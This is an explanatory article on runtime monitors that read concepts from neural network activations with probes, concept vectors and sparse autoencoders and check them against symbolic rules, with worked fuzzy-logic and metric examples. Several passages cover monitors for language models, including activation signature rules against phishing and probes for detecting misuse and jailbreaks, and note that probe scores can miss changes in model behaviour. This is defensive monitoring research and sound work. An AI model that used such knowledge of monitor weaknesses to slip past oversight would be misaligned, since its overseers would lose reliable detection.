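# Monitoring neural networks by checking internal concept detections against symbolic domain knowledge

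## What the method does and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program that learns a task from examples, so it has no written instructions for engineers to inspect for errors. Engineers who put networks into cars or chatbots therefore look for ways to catch mistakes as they happen. One way is to compare what the network detects internally with what people already know. Small add-on models read the numbers inside the network and estimate whether a nameable thing, such as an arm or a threat, is present. A separate program checks those estimates against written rules and raises an alarm when a rule calls for one. Researchers first built such monitors for image recognition, and since 2025 they have built similar ones for large language models, the networks behind chatbots.

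A camera system is looking for pedestrians, and a man stands behind a parked van with only one arm in view. The system's final output lists no person, but the middle layers of its neural network respond strongly to an arm at the edge of the van. An arm belongs to a person, so the system has probably made a mistake, and a monitor that checks the network against this rule raises an alarm. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022), in *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, built a monitor of this kind for two existing object detectors.

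The two readings can disagree because the final output covers only a small part of what the network computes. Labeling costs money, so developers train object detectors to output a short list of classes that includes "person" but usually not "arm". The network can still represent arms internally, since they help it find people. When a van hides most of the body, the evidence from an arm may be too weak for the network to output "person", but a monitor can still read that evidence inside the network.

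### From activations to rules

A neural network consists of layers, each made up of units. A unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by learned weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation. An object detector takes a photograph's pixel values as input, computes many layers of activations, and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence.

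A concept is a property or thing that people can name, such as "wheel", "red" or "payment request". Activity inside vision networks can correspond to concepts. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared single units with labelled images and found mostly colour and texture detectors in the lower layers, with more detectors for objects and their parts higher up. Many activations match no concept, though, so they are poorly suited to rules. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, call rules over raw neuron values "opaque and uninformative" from a system safety standpoint.

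A concept detector is a small model that takes in activations and returns a score for how strongly one concept is present. Often it is a probe, a simple and usually linear classifier that researchers train on activations from examples with and without the concept. The alternative is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), which needs no labels. It re-expresses a layer's activations as a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at any moment, and people then try to name each feature by looking at what activates it. Spanioli and David (2026) acknowledge in *GateWatch* that many SAE features can be described this way but some cannot.

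People write the rules one at a time or derive them from an ontology, a formal list of concepts and the relations between them, such as "is a kind of" and "is part of". For example, the entry "an arm is part of a person" yields the rule "where there is an arm, there is usually a person". *Runtime Verification of Computer Vision Deep Neural Networks against Symbolic Constraints*, a thesis proposal from the University of Lübeck, starts with just these two relations, applied to driving, a domain that already has full ontologies.

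The program that applies the rules is a runtime monitor, which watches a system in operation and raises an alarm when some condition holds. Laboratory tests use labelled images to detect errors such as a missed pedestrian, but a monitor on the road has no labels and must rely on indirect checks. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists a second sensor, domain knowledge, consistency over time, and inspection of how the network reaches its decision. The arm rule combines domain knowledge with inspection of the network's decision process.

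### The four steps

In the case of the man behind the van, the monitor works as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. Read the concepts. The image passes through the detector as usual. From the activations of a middle layer, the arm probe computes a score of 0.9 for a patch at the edge of the van. The detector itself stays as it was.
2. Turn the readings into truth values. "There is an arm here" gets the value 0.9. "There is a person here" gets 0.1, from the detector's own output. The monitor can cut both at 0.5, which leaves a plain true and a plain false, or it can keep the numbers and use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value between 0 and 1. The numbers should also be calibrated: among patches that score 0.9, about nine in ten should really contain an arm.
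3. Evaluate the rules. "If there is an arm here, there is a person here" fails in one situation only, an arm without a person. That is the situation at the van.
4. Act on the breach. The car might slow down, or the system might discard that part of the prediction and save the image for engineers. Speed matters here. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a perception system that handles ten frames a second; at 50 km/h a car covers about 1.4 metres from one frame to the next, so an alarm that arrives many frames late may be useless.

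An alarm does not show which part failed. The detector may have missed a person, the arm probe may have responded to a branch, or the scene may contain an exception to the rule, such as a shop mannequin. The absence of an alarm does not show that the detector is right, either. If the middle layers also fail to respond to the arm, the "if" part of the rule is false, so the rule counts as satisfied and the monitor misses the man behind the van, as the detector did.

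### Constraint rules and signature rules

The arm rule is a constraint rule, which states how things should be. The monitor raises an alarm when the readings break it. A signature rule instead describes a forbidden pattern and triggers an alarm when the readings match it. Signatures are common in computer security, where defenders use tools such as Snort and YARA to share descriptions of known attacks.

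*GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) applied that practice to the activations of language models. One of its example rules targets phishing. Under this rule, the model refuses when it is creating content for a user and that content directs someone to click, grant access or hand over personal information. Other possible responses are to stop the model, replace its output with a prepared text, or change its activations to steer it away from such content.

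The two kinds of rule are logically interchangeable, because "not both A and B" means the same as "if A, then not B". For example, the phishing signature can become the constraint "if the model is creating content, the content does not ask for clicks, access or personal information", and the arm rule can become the signature "an arm and no person".

The arm rule and the phishing rule draw on different sources of knowledge, so their alarms mean different things. The arm rule is based on a fact about bodies, so a violation suggests that at least one reading is wrong. Its author doesn't need to foresee vans, fog or any other reason a detector might fail. The phishing rule is based on experience of what misuse looks like. When it matches, every reading may be correct, but it is still unclear whether the pattern amounts to misuse. For example, an ordinary newsletter that ends with "click here"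 would seem to match it too.

Neurosymbolic AI, the field that combines neural networks with symbolic reasoning, has a similar distinction. In *The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (2025), a rule can either constrain the predictions of separate models or define one concept in terms of others. The phishing rule is close to a definition because it states what counts as phishing.

### What the method is not

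Rules can also be used during training. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, added a penalty to the training objective that grows as the network's outputs become less likely to satisfy a logical rule. Training with this penalty changes the network so that it breaks the rule less often, whereas a monitor leaves the network unchanged and looks for the violations that still occur. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026), in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI*, place both uses of rules in the middle of a scale of assurance that runs from networks trained without any stated requirements to networks that meet their requirements by design.

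Formal verification is more ambitious than monitoring because it tries to prove, before deployment, that a network obeys a property on every input in a specified set. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) write in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that it "remains an open problem, despite significant efforts". A rule about arms is also awkward to prove for a detector that has no output called "arm".

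The most similar method is a monitor that flags statistically unusual activations without naming any concept. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018) describes a monitor that records which units are on and off for the training images and raises an alarm at any other pattern. At the strictest setting, the monitor for a traffic-sign network flagged about 33% of images, although the network misclassified only about 3%. An unfamiliar pattern is often harmless, and the alarm comes with no reason that a person could check. Monitors for out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, those unlike the training data, have the same weakness. Dario and colleagues point out that a network may handle some unfamiliar inputs well and fail on familiar ones.

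### How to tell whether a monitor is any good

Suppose a monitor watches a pedestrian detector over 1,000 images, and the detector misses someone in 50 of them. The counts below are invented.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector missed a person | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Detector was right | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of faults that raise an alarm, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Precision is the share of alarms that point to a real fault, here 40 of 135, or about 30%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of sound cases that raise an alarm, here 95 of 950, or 10%. Accuracy would mislead here because this monitor is correct on 895 of the 1,000 images, while one that never raised an alarm would be correct on 950.

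Precision depends heavily on how common faults are. If the detector had missed someone in only 10 of the 1,000 images, the same recall and false positive rate would give 8 true alarms and 99 false ones, and precision would drop to about 7%. *Machine Learning of Protein Interactions in Fungal Secretory Pathways* describes the same effect in predicting which proteins interact. When true cases are rare, even a moderate false positive rate can produce more false alarms than true ones.

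Most monitors produce a graded score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more faults but raises more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate, summarizes performance across all thresholds in one number. It equals the chance that a random faulty case scores higher than a random sound one. Suppose two faulty images score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The faulty image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a sound image, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

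A perfect monitor has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5 however rare the faults are. *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* defends the measure partly on this ground. This stability is also a drawback for someone who has to answer the alarms, because with 10 faults instead of 50, precision would fall from 30% to 7% but the AUROC would stay the same. Some studies instead report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold where the monitor handles 95% of the relevant cases correctly. Authors differ on whether the relevant cases are the sound ones it should accept or the faulty ones it should catch, so the figure means little without its definition.

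### A short history

Systematic concept reading in vision networks dates from 2017 and 2018. Bau and colleagues matched concepts to single units. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used example images to learn a direction in the space of activations, without retraining the network. In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) represented a concept by a weighted combination of many units. In the same years, Xu and colleagues, among others, turned logic into a training loss. Schwalbe and colleagues combined concept reading and logic for monitoring in 2022. However, the Lübeck proposal describes their demonstration as a very small setup and leaves open how many of a network's failures break any known rule.

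Work on language models followed. In *ActivationReasoning*, Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025) treated SAE features as logical statements and applied user-written rules to them, for example to infer "Golden Gate Bridge" from "bridge", "San Francisco" and "USA". Rozenfeld and colleagues published their signature rules in January 2026. In November Spanioli and David presented very small logical rules, averaging 3.8 SAE features each. These rules have the same form as the method's, but an algorithm finds them from labelled examples instead of taking them from someone's knowledge of the domain. Spanioli and David also report that Google and Anthropic had by then explored probes in user-facing systems to detect misuse and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards.

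## How concepts are read out of a network

To check a rule about arms, a monitor needs a detector for arms. Most concept detectors are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and compare the sum with a threshold. They differ mainly in the data their weights come from, which may be labelled images, captions, labelled sentences or a large body of unlabelled data.

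### Directions and masks from labelled images

A layer with 512 units produces 512 activations for each input, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 512-dimensional space. If the points for images of striped things fall mostly on one side of a flat boundary, the vector perpendicular to the boundary and pointing to that side represents "striped". Kim and colleagues named this vector a concept activation vector (CAV). To find it, they collected images of the concept (30 were enough in some experiments) and a set of random images, ran both through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. For a new image with activations a, the classifier's score is v·a + b, where v is the CAV and b is a constant. The score is positive if the image falls on the concept's side of the boundary. This method needs only one label per image.

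This procedure always returns a vector, even if the "concept" is a random set of images. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times, with new random images. They kept a concept only if its measured effect on a class differed consistently from chance.

The vector for a real concept also shifts with the choice of random images. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) proves that the vector's variance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the number of random images. The paper's experiments on image, text and tabular data were consistent with this.

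*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) shows three problems with concept vectors that more random images do not fix. Vectors for the same concept in different layers do not have the same effect on the network, a vector can respond to several concepts at once, and it can depend on where in the image the concept appears. For example, a vector trained on stripes at the left of the image may respond less to stripes at the right. In a skin-cancer application, the choice of negative examples also substantially changed what a vector meant. For rule checking, the mixing of concepts is probably the worst of these problems, because a rule that relates stripes to redness tests very little if one vector responds to both.

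A single score per image also gives no location, and a pedestrian monitor needs to know where the arm is. Convolutional networks, the usual kind for images, keep this information. Each layer outputs a stack of activation maps, one for each filter that the network slides across the image. At a position p, the maps together supply a vector a(p). A 1×1 convolution applies the same weights w at every position, and a sigmoid function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), turns each sum into a number between 0 and 1:

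m(p) = σ(w·a(p) + b)

The result is a mask that is bright where the concept seems to be. In *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, Schwalbe (2021) extended the Net2Vec method to segment body parts from the activations of object detectors, and found that the networks represented body parts in mostly the same way whatever the person's size in the image. Schwalbe and colleagues then trained such masks for eyes, arms, wrists, legs and ankles.

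Labels for masks take more work to produce, because they must show which pixels belong to the concept. Schwalbe and colleagues derived theirs from a public dataset in which annotators had marked body points such as wrists and eyes, so even the "true" masks were approximate. The predicted masks matched these only roughly, as measured by intersection over union, the area that both masks cover divided by the area that either covers. Scores ranged from 0.18 for wrists to 0.44 for eyes in Mask R-CNN, the larger of the two detectors, and from 0.14 for ankles to 0.34 for eyes in the smaller EfficientDet D1. The activation maps also have a lower resolution than the photograph, so an enlarged arm mask can extend past the edge of the person and break the arm rule even when nothing is wrong.

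### Concepts defined by text

Captions can replace concept labels. Training on captioned pictures teaches a vision-language model such as CLIP to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings, which are vectors that summarize an input. The embedding of the caption "a photo of a metallic object" therefore gives a direction for "metallic", but that direction is in CLIP's embedding space, which differs from that of the network being monitored.

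Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, connected the monitored network's embedding space to CLIP's with an affine map. If z is the monitored network's embedding of an image, they looked for a matrix M and a vector d that bring Mz + d as close as possible to CLIP's embedding of the same image. Training the map requires images but no labels. They trained it for ResNet18, an image classifier, on about 21,000 images from ten classes. For each of 18 concepts, they wrote several captions and averaged their CLIP embeddings.

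The detector then compares two concept names by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For a picture of a truck, one expects

cos(Mz + d, wheels) > cos(Mz + d, ears)

Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs*, evaluated comparisons between two concept names while the classifier was running. Each comparison ranks the two names but doesn't give the probability that an image contains, for example, wheels. To express "this image has wheels", Mangal and colleagues required "wheels" to rank above every concept on a list of irrelevant ones, so the result depends on which concepts are on the list.

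The length of Mz + d appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels, leaving a weighted sum of the numbers in z compared with a constant. A text-defined detector is therefore a linear classifier on the network's activations, like a CAV, but its weights come from captions and the map.

Both the map and CLIP can fail. Mangal and colleagues reported an R² of 0.786 on test images, so the map accounted for about 79% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings. CLIP also handles some concepts poorly. For trucks, the expected rankings held consistently except those involving the concept "text", the lettering on a vehicle.

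Such failures can be hard to interpret. In one of their examples, ResNet18 classified a plane as a ship. CLIP classified the photograph correctly when given it directly, but chose "ship" when its classifier received the mapped embedding. Mangal and colleagues took this as evidence that the map does not align the two spaces faithfully. Hu and colleagues, who assume the map is good, would attribute the disagreement to the part of ResNet18 that computes the embedding. If they are right, the map worked as monitoring requires, because it preserved ResNet18's mistake. One image is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

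### Probes in language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a vector of activations for every token at every layer. A probe usually takes the vector at the last token of a passage. The simplest way to train one is to average the activations of texts that contain the concept, average those of texts that do not, and draw an arrow from the second average to the first:

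d = (ā⁺ − ā⁻) / ‖ā⁺ − ā⁻‖

Here ā⁺ and ā⁻ are the two averages, and dividing by the distance between them gives the arrow a length of 1. The score of a new text is a·d.

In an invented layer with two units, two messages with a payment request have activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), and two without one have (0, 2) and (2, 0). The averages are (5, 4) and (1, 1). Dividing their difference, (4, 3), by its length, 5, gives d = (0.8, 0.6). The first average scores 0.8 × 5 + 0.6 × 4 = 6.4 and the second scores 1.4, so the midpoint, 3.9, can serve as the threshold. The probe detects a payment request in a new message at (3, 4), which scores 4.8, but not in one at (2, 3), which scores 3.4.

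The method ignores how widely the activations scatter around their averages. Suppose the messages with a request had been at (4, 9) and (4, 1), and those without at (1, 6) and (1, −4). The averages are now (4, 5) and (1, 1), so d = (0.6, 0.8) and the threshold is again 3.9. The message at (4, 1) scores only 3.2 and the one at (1, 6) scores 5.4, so the probe gets both wrong. The first unit alone would separate the groups, because its activation is 4 for every message with a request and 1 for every message without one.

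Logistic regression can find that solution. It computes σ(w·a + b), a number between 0 and 1, and adjusts w and b until the outputs for the labelled examples are close to their labels. Because it can fit chance patterns in a small sample, practitioners usually add a penalty on large weights, called regularization.

*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether language models represent cause and effect, used a standard regularized probe. It kept each question and its reversed version together in either the training data or the test data, so that the probe could not score well by recognizing a near-copy.

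A difference-of-means probe can work with very few labels. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) built one from ten pairs of texts, each pairing a text that complies with a regulation with one that violates it. The probe reached a mean AUROC of 0.952 on held-out cases from the same regulatory domains. But they needed more labelled data to choose the layer and the threshold.

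The probe did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. When each of eleven collections was left out of training in turn and used for testing, the mean AUROC fell to 0.728, the same as a simple word-count model's. Training only on safety data and testing on compliance data, or the reverse, gave results near chance. Thresholds transferred even less well than directions. Using one fixed threshold across domains raised false positive rates to between 77% and 94%.

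*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can also reach high accuracy by memorizing which words go with which label. Researchers test for this by giving words random labels. If a probe learns those just as easily, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about the concept. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) adds comparisons with a language model with random weights and a classifier that receives only the raw input, to check whether training put the information in the network. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026), probes trained on lists of sentences were sensitive to small changes in the text and its numbering.

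### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels. Its encoder turns an activation vector a into a longer vector z, with one entry for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds a as a weighted sum of learned directions:

a ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Training reduces the reconstruction error while keeping few features active. An SAE for one layer of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, can have 73,728 features.

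Somebody must still work out which features correspond to "payment request", and labels come back in at this point. Helff and colleagues compared three ways to build a detector from features, using tokens labelled for each concept:

- A single feature: the one whose average activation on the concept's tokens exceeds its average on other tokens by the most.
- A weighted set: the few features with the largest such differences, combined in a weighted sum.
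- A shallow decision tree: a short series of yes/no tests on feature values, which can require one feature and exclude another. A tree for hate speech could respond to slurs but not when features for educational text are active.

The detectors were tested on 14 categories of unsafe text with Llama-3.1-8B. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of positive and negative cases that a detector gets right, and guessing scores 50%. Taking the most active feature gave 57.9%, single features chosen by difference gave 73.4%, sets of five gave 79.2%, and trees gave 83.0%. For terrorism, the single feature was near chance at 52.2%, while the tree reached 86.0%. For hate speech, however, the weighted set scored 79.7% and the tree only 70.7%. No detector exceeded 67% on misinformation or non-violent unethical behaviour, probably because the SAE had no features that matched those categories well.

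Recent work has lowered expectations of what SAE features represent. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested whether SAEs could recover the 3,200 known directions used to generate a set of artificial activations. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, the SAEs explained 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%. A monitor for rare misuse would depend on rare features, which the first three designs mostly missed.

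Nobody knows the true features of real language models, so Korznikov and colleagues compared normal SAEs with versions whose components were fixed at random values or kept close to them. The restricted versions scored 0.87 against 0.90 on a measure of how well the features can be described in words, and 0.69 against 0.72 on a test of how well individual features match known concepts. These results are mainly evidence that the standard tests barely distinguish a trained dictionary of features from a largely random one. A particular feature may still be a good detector, but a convincing description of it is weak evidence for that.

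Making the dictionary larger does not reliably help either. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compared the features of vision models with human-annotated concepts in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. They found that larger dictionaries could match those concepts less well when the annotated attributes changed.

When labels exist, a supervised probe is now the safer choice. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) cites evaluations in which sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not consistently beat simple linear baselines. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted large errors in a particle's estimated direction with an AUROC of 0.925, while no single SAE feature passed the validation tests for that task. The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained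 on the labels and could combine all 256 dimensions. SAE features are still useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to label.

### Why a rule needs calibrated scores

A rule uses a detector's score as a truth value, so a patch that scores 0.8 for "arm" should be more likely to contain an arm than one that scores 0.6. Suppose instead that 50% of the patches scoring 0.8 contain an arm, but 70% of those scoring 0.6 do. A monitor that starts with the highest scores would then act on the weaker evidence first. Calibration also requires each score to match the actual frequency, so that 80% of the patches scoring 0.8 contain an arm. This matters when a rule compares an arm score from one model with a person score from another, because the two must be on the same scale.

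To measure calibration, researchers group predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its predictions that are correct. The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by group size. The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any group.

Schwalbe and colleagues found that the choice of training loss, the quantity that training minimizes, had a large effect. An arm fills few of an image's pixels, so a model can get a low loss by mostly predicting background. Class-balanced cross-entropy counters this by giving the rare arm pixels more weight, and Dice loss does so by rewarding overlap between the predicted and true masks. The table shows averages over the five body parts in Mask R-CNN. The correction in the last column is a Laplace approximation.

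| Training loss | Intersection over union | Maximum calibration error | The same error after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain cross-entropy | about 0.30 | 0.146 | 0.140 |
| Dice | 0.265 | 0.621 | 0.451 |
| Class-balanced cross-entropy | 0.115 | 0.879 | 0.772 |

Dice loss produced masks nearly as good as those from plain cross-entropy, but its scores were far worse calibrated. Its expected calibration error was still only 0.010, probably because easy background pixels dominate that average. The maximum calibration error shows how unreliable the intermediate scores are, and a rule is most likely to give a wrong result on those scores.

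Giving a rare class extra weight in the loss inflates its scores. If arms fill 1% of pixels and the loss weights each arm pixel 99 times as heavily as a background pixel, the model learns odds that are 99 times too high. A pixel with a 10% chance of being an arm has true odds of 1 to 9, but the model learns odds of 11 to 1 and outputs about 0.92.

The Laplace approximation treats the concept detector's weights as uncertain, with a bell-shaped distribution around the trained values that is wider where the data constrain them less. It averages the predictions over that distribution, which tends to pull overconfident scores towards the middle. The calculation is feasible because each concept detector is a single small layer, and it leaves the object detector unchanged. For Dice loss, it cut the expected error from 0.010 to 0.001, but the maximum error stayed at 0.451. Schwalbe and colleagues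 therefore used plain cross-entropy, for which the correction brought only minor gains.

Because projections, cosine similarities and SAE activations are not probabilities, a monitor must either convert them to probabilities or apply a threshold. Helff and colleagues chose the threshold with the best balanced accuracy on labelled data. The false positive rates that Sadhu and colleagues measured across domains show how badly such a threshold can fail on new material.

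### Readable concepts and used concepts

A network can carry information that has no influence on its output. A photograph's brightness, for example, may be easy to read from a layer even if nothing later in the network depends on it. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* describes a case in which researchers disturbed a language model's activations for one sentence in a list and asked the model which sentence it was. A linear probe could recover the location even when the model's answer was wrong.

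An intervention test checks whether the network uses a concept by changing the activations and observing the output. One can remove the concept's direction from the activations, or replace the value along that direction with the value from another input. If the network does use the concept, the output should change in the way one would expect from changing the concept.

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested probes that predict a person's year of birth from the activations of Llama-2-7B. They took the prompt for one person, replaced the activations' value along the probe's direction with the value for someone born in another decade, and checked whether the model's predicted decade moved accordingly. An unregularized probe fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.067 against 0.251 for a regularized one. But in the intervention test its error was 13.7, the same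 as with no intervention. The regularized probe's error was 7.1, close to the 6.4 of a direction trained directly on the intervention.

The formula for the probe's weights explains the reversal. Along each independent direction in the activations, the weight is

w = c / (s² + λ/n)

where c is the direction's covariance with the target, s² is its variance, n is the number of examples and λ sets the strength of the regularization. Suppose one direction has variance 4 and covariance 1, and another has variance 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Without regularization (λ = 0) their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the nearly constant direction dominates the probe. With λ/n = 0.1 the weights become about 0.24 and 0.01. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing λ by the intervention test instead of by predictive accuracy. Too much regularization made the probes less faithful again. Their experiments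 cover probes for continuous quantities, so the size of the effect may differ for yes/no concepts.

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap in a probe for truth. They broke the probe's direction down into SAE features of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, then ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe and separately by how sensitive the model's true-or-false answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists. Removing features that ranked high on both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only on alignment with the probe and 1% for random features. The model still answered with a valid "True" or "False" every time, so the flips were not a sign of general damage.

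Only some rules require the monitor to read a concept that the network uses. In the example of the man behind the van, the monitor caught the error because the detector's output did not reflect the arm, so the rule did not require this. A rule about why a language model gave an answer does require a concept that the model used to produce it. If the probe's score comes mostly from features that the answer does not depend on, the model's behaviour can change while the score stays the same.

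## How domain knowledge becomes a score

To decide whether an arm score of 0.8 should raise an alarm, a monitor needs a rule that relates the arm to something else, a function that combines the scores into one truth value, and a threshold below which that value counts as a violation. Two monitors with the same detectors and rule can disagree if their designers chose different functions or thresholds.

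### Where rules come from

For object detection, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid take rules from laws, physical constraints and typical anatomy. One physical rule is that "road users usually do not fly", and one anatomical rule is that "heads and limbs belong to a person". A rule based on traffic law could be that cars keep to the road. Such rules often have exceptions, which may be concentrated in particular groups of people. For example, a rule that people have two legs would count against correct detections of amputees. Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid warn that anatomical assumptions can lead to unfair safety guarantees.

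Ontologies supply rules in large numbers. SUMO, OpenCyc and Yago are general-purpose ontologies that cover everyday things, and each "is a" entry in them translates directly into logic. "A cat is an animal" becomes

for all v: cat(v) → animal(v)

where the arrow means "if … then".

An "is part of" rule involves two objects. Van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen (2020), in *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Logic Operators*, use this example:

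for all x, y: chair(x) AND partOf(y, x) → cushion(y) OR armrest(y)

The rule applies to a system whose only names for chair parts are "cushion" and "armrest". If the system also detected chair legs, every leg would violate the rule, so a list of parts has to be complete before it can serve as a rule.

Spatial rules relate positions, as in "a person on top of a bike is usually a cyclist". Closeness can have a degree of truth, which Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid calculate as exp(−d²/2σ²), where d is the distance between two pixels and σ sets how fast the value falls. With σ at 6 pixels, "close by" has a truth value of 0.80 at a distance of 4 pixels and 0.14 at 12. This tolerance helps when a coarse arm mask extends slightly past the edge of a person. Other rules cover time, such as "a car does not vanish between two video frames".

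Rules can also come from training. In *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning* (2023), Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues describe a classifier that builds a rule for each input. One small network selects the concepts that matter for a class, and another determines whether each should be present or absent. For "banana", the rule might be "yellow and not round", with "soft" left out because bananas can be soft or hard. The classifier then evaluates the rule on the concept scores and uses the truth value as its prediction. Such a rule summarizes the training data, including any errors, so it is a weaker independent check than a fact about anatomy. Markov logic networks are a compromise in which people write the rules and training sets their weights.

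### Con_spec and the truck rule

Con_spec, the specification language of Mangal and colleagues, avoids the question of how high a concept score must be. It has two basic statements. One, predict(truck), is true if the classifier's top class for the image is "truck". The other compares two concepts: wheels > ears is true if "wheels" scores higher than "ears". Rules join these statements with NOT, AND, OR and "if … then". The truck rule is

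predict(truck) → wheels > ears

A second rule works in the opposite direction. For a classifier with the classes cat, dog, bird, car and truck, it requires the output "truck" or "car" whenever an image has the concepts "metallic" and "wheels" but not "ears". The first rule can reveal a truck label given for the wrong reasons, and the second a truck that the classifier missed. Whether each rule is true or false for a given image depends on the concept scores as well as the classifier, so replacing CLIP with another vision-language model could change the result.

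Mangal and colleagues expect experts to write such rules, but for their case study they derived them from labels. They treated a concept as relevant to a class if more than 70% of the class's training images were labeled with that concept. Trucks had six relevant concepts: wheels, tall, long, rectangular, metallic and text. Pairing each of these with the 12 remaining concepts gave 72 comparisons for trucks, and the ten classes gave 522 in total. A relevant concept can still be absent from almost 30% of a class's training images, so a genuine image of the class can violate a comparison derived this way.

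Mangal and colleagues then tried to prove the rules for whole regions of the classifier's embedding space. For the truck rule, a solver searched a region for any point that the classifier would label "truck" even though "ears" scored higher than "wheels". The search took at most a few seconds because the classifier's last layer and the comparison of two concepts are both linear. They tried this only for comparisons that held on more than 95% of training images, and even these held only in small regions. Each region was a box around the embeddings of known images. A box in 512 dimensions contains many points that no real image produces, and they attribute many of the violations to such points. A runtime monitor avoids this problem because it evaluates only the embeddings of images it receives. They left runtime monitoring to future work, and Hu and colleagues took it up in 2025.

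### Truth functions

When concept scores lie between 0 and 1, the logical operations need definitions for those values. The table gives the usual definitions for three fuzzy logics and for Boolean logic, which first converts every score to true or false using a threshold t.

| Operation | Boolean | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NOT a | a < t | 1 − a | 1 − a | 1 − a |
| a AND b | a ≥ t and b ≥ t | max(0, a + b − 1) | min(a, b) | a·b |
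| a OR b | a ≥ t or b ≥ t | min(1, a + b) | max(a, b) | a + b − a·b |
| If a then b (strong) | a < t or b ≥ t | min(1, 1 − a + b) | max(1 − a, b) | 1 − a + a·b |
| If a then b (residuated) | a < t or b ≥ t | min(1, 1 − a + b) | 1 if a ≤ b, else b | min(1, b/a) |

All four logics agree when every input is exactly 0 or 1, but they differ for values in between. Fuzzy logic has two versions of "if a then b". Strong implication means "not a, or b". Residuated implication is the largest truth value whose AND with a does not exceed b.

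In Van Krieken and colleagues' example of the chair rule, one object scores 0.9 for "chair". A second object scores 0.95 for being part of the first, 0.5 for "cushion" and 0.1 for "armrest". In product logic, the "if" side is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 and the "then" side is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.05 = 0.55. Strong implication gives a truth value of 1 − 0.855 + 0.855 × 0.55, or about 0.62. The alarm value is 1 minus the truth value, here 0.38. The same scores give an alarm of 0.25 in Łukasiewicz logic and 0.5 in Gödel logic. In Boolean logic with a threshold of 0.5, the alarm is 0 because the cushion score just reaches the threshold. If that score fell to 0.49, the Boolean alarm would jump to 1, while the other three would rise by 0.01 or less.

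For the rule "if body part, then person", let a be the body-part score and b the person score at one pixel. With strong implication, the alarm values reduce to short formulas:

| | Boolean, cut at 0.5 | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 1 if a ≥ 0.5 and b < 0.5, else 0 | max(0, a − b) | min(a, 1 − b) | a·(1 − b) |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.3 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.56 |
| a = 0.55, b = 0.45 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

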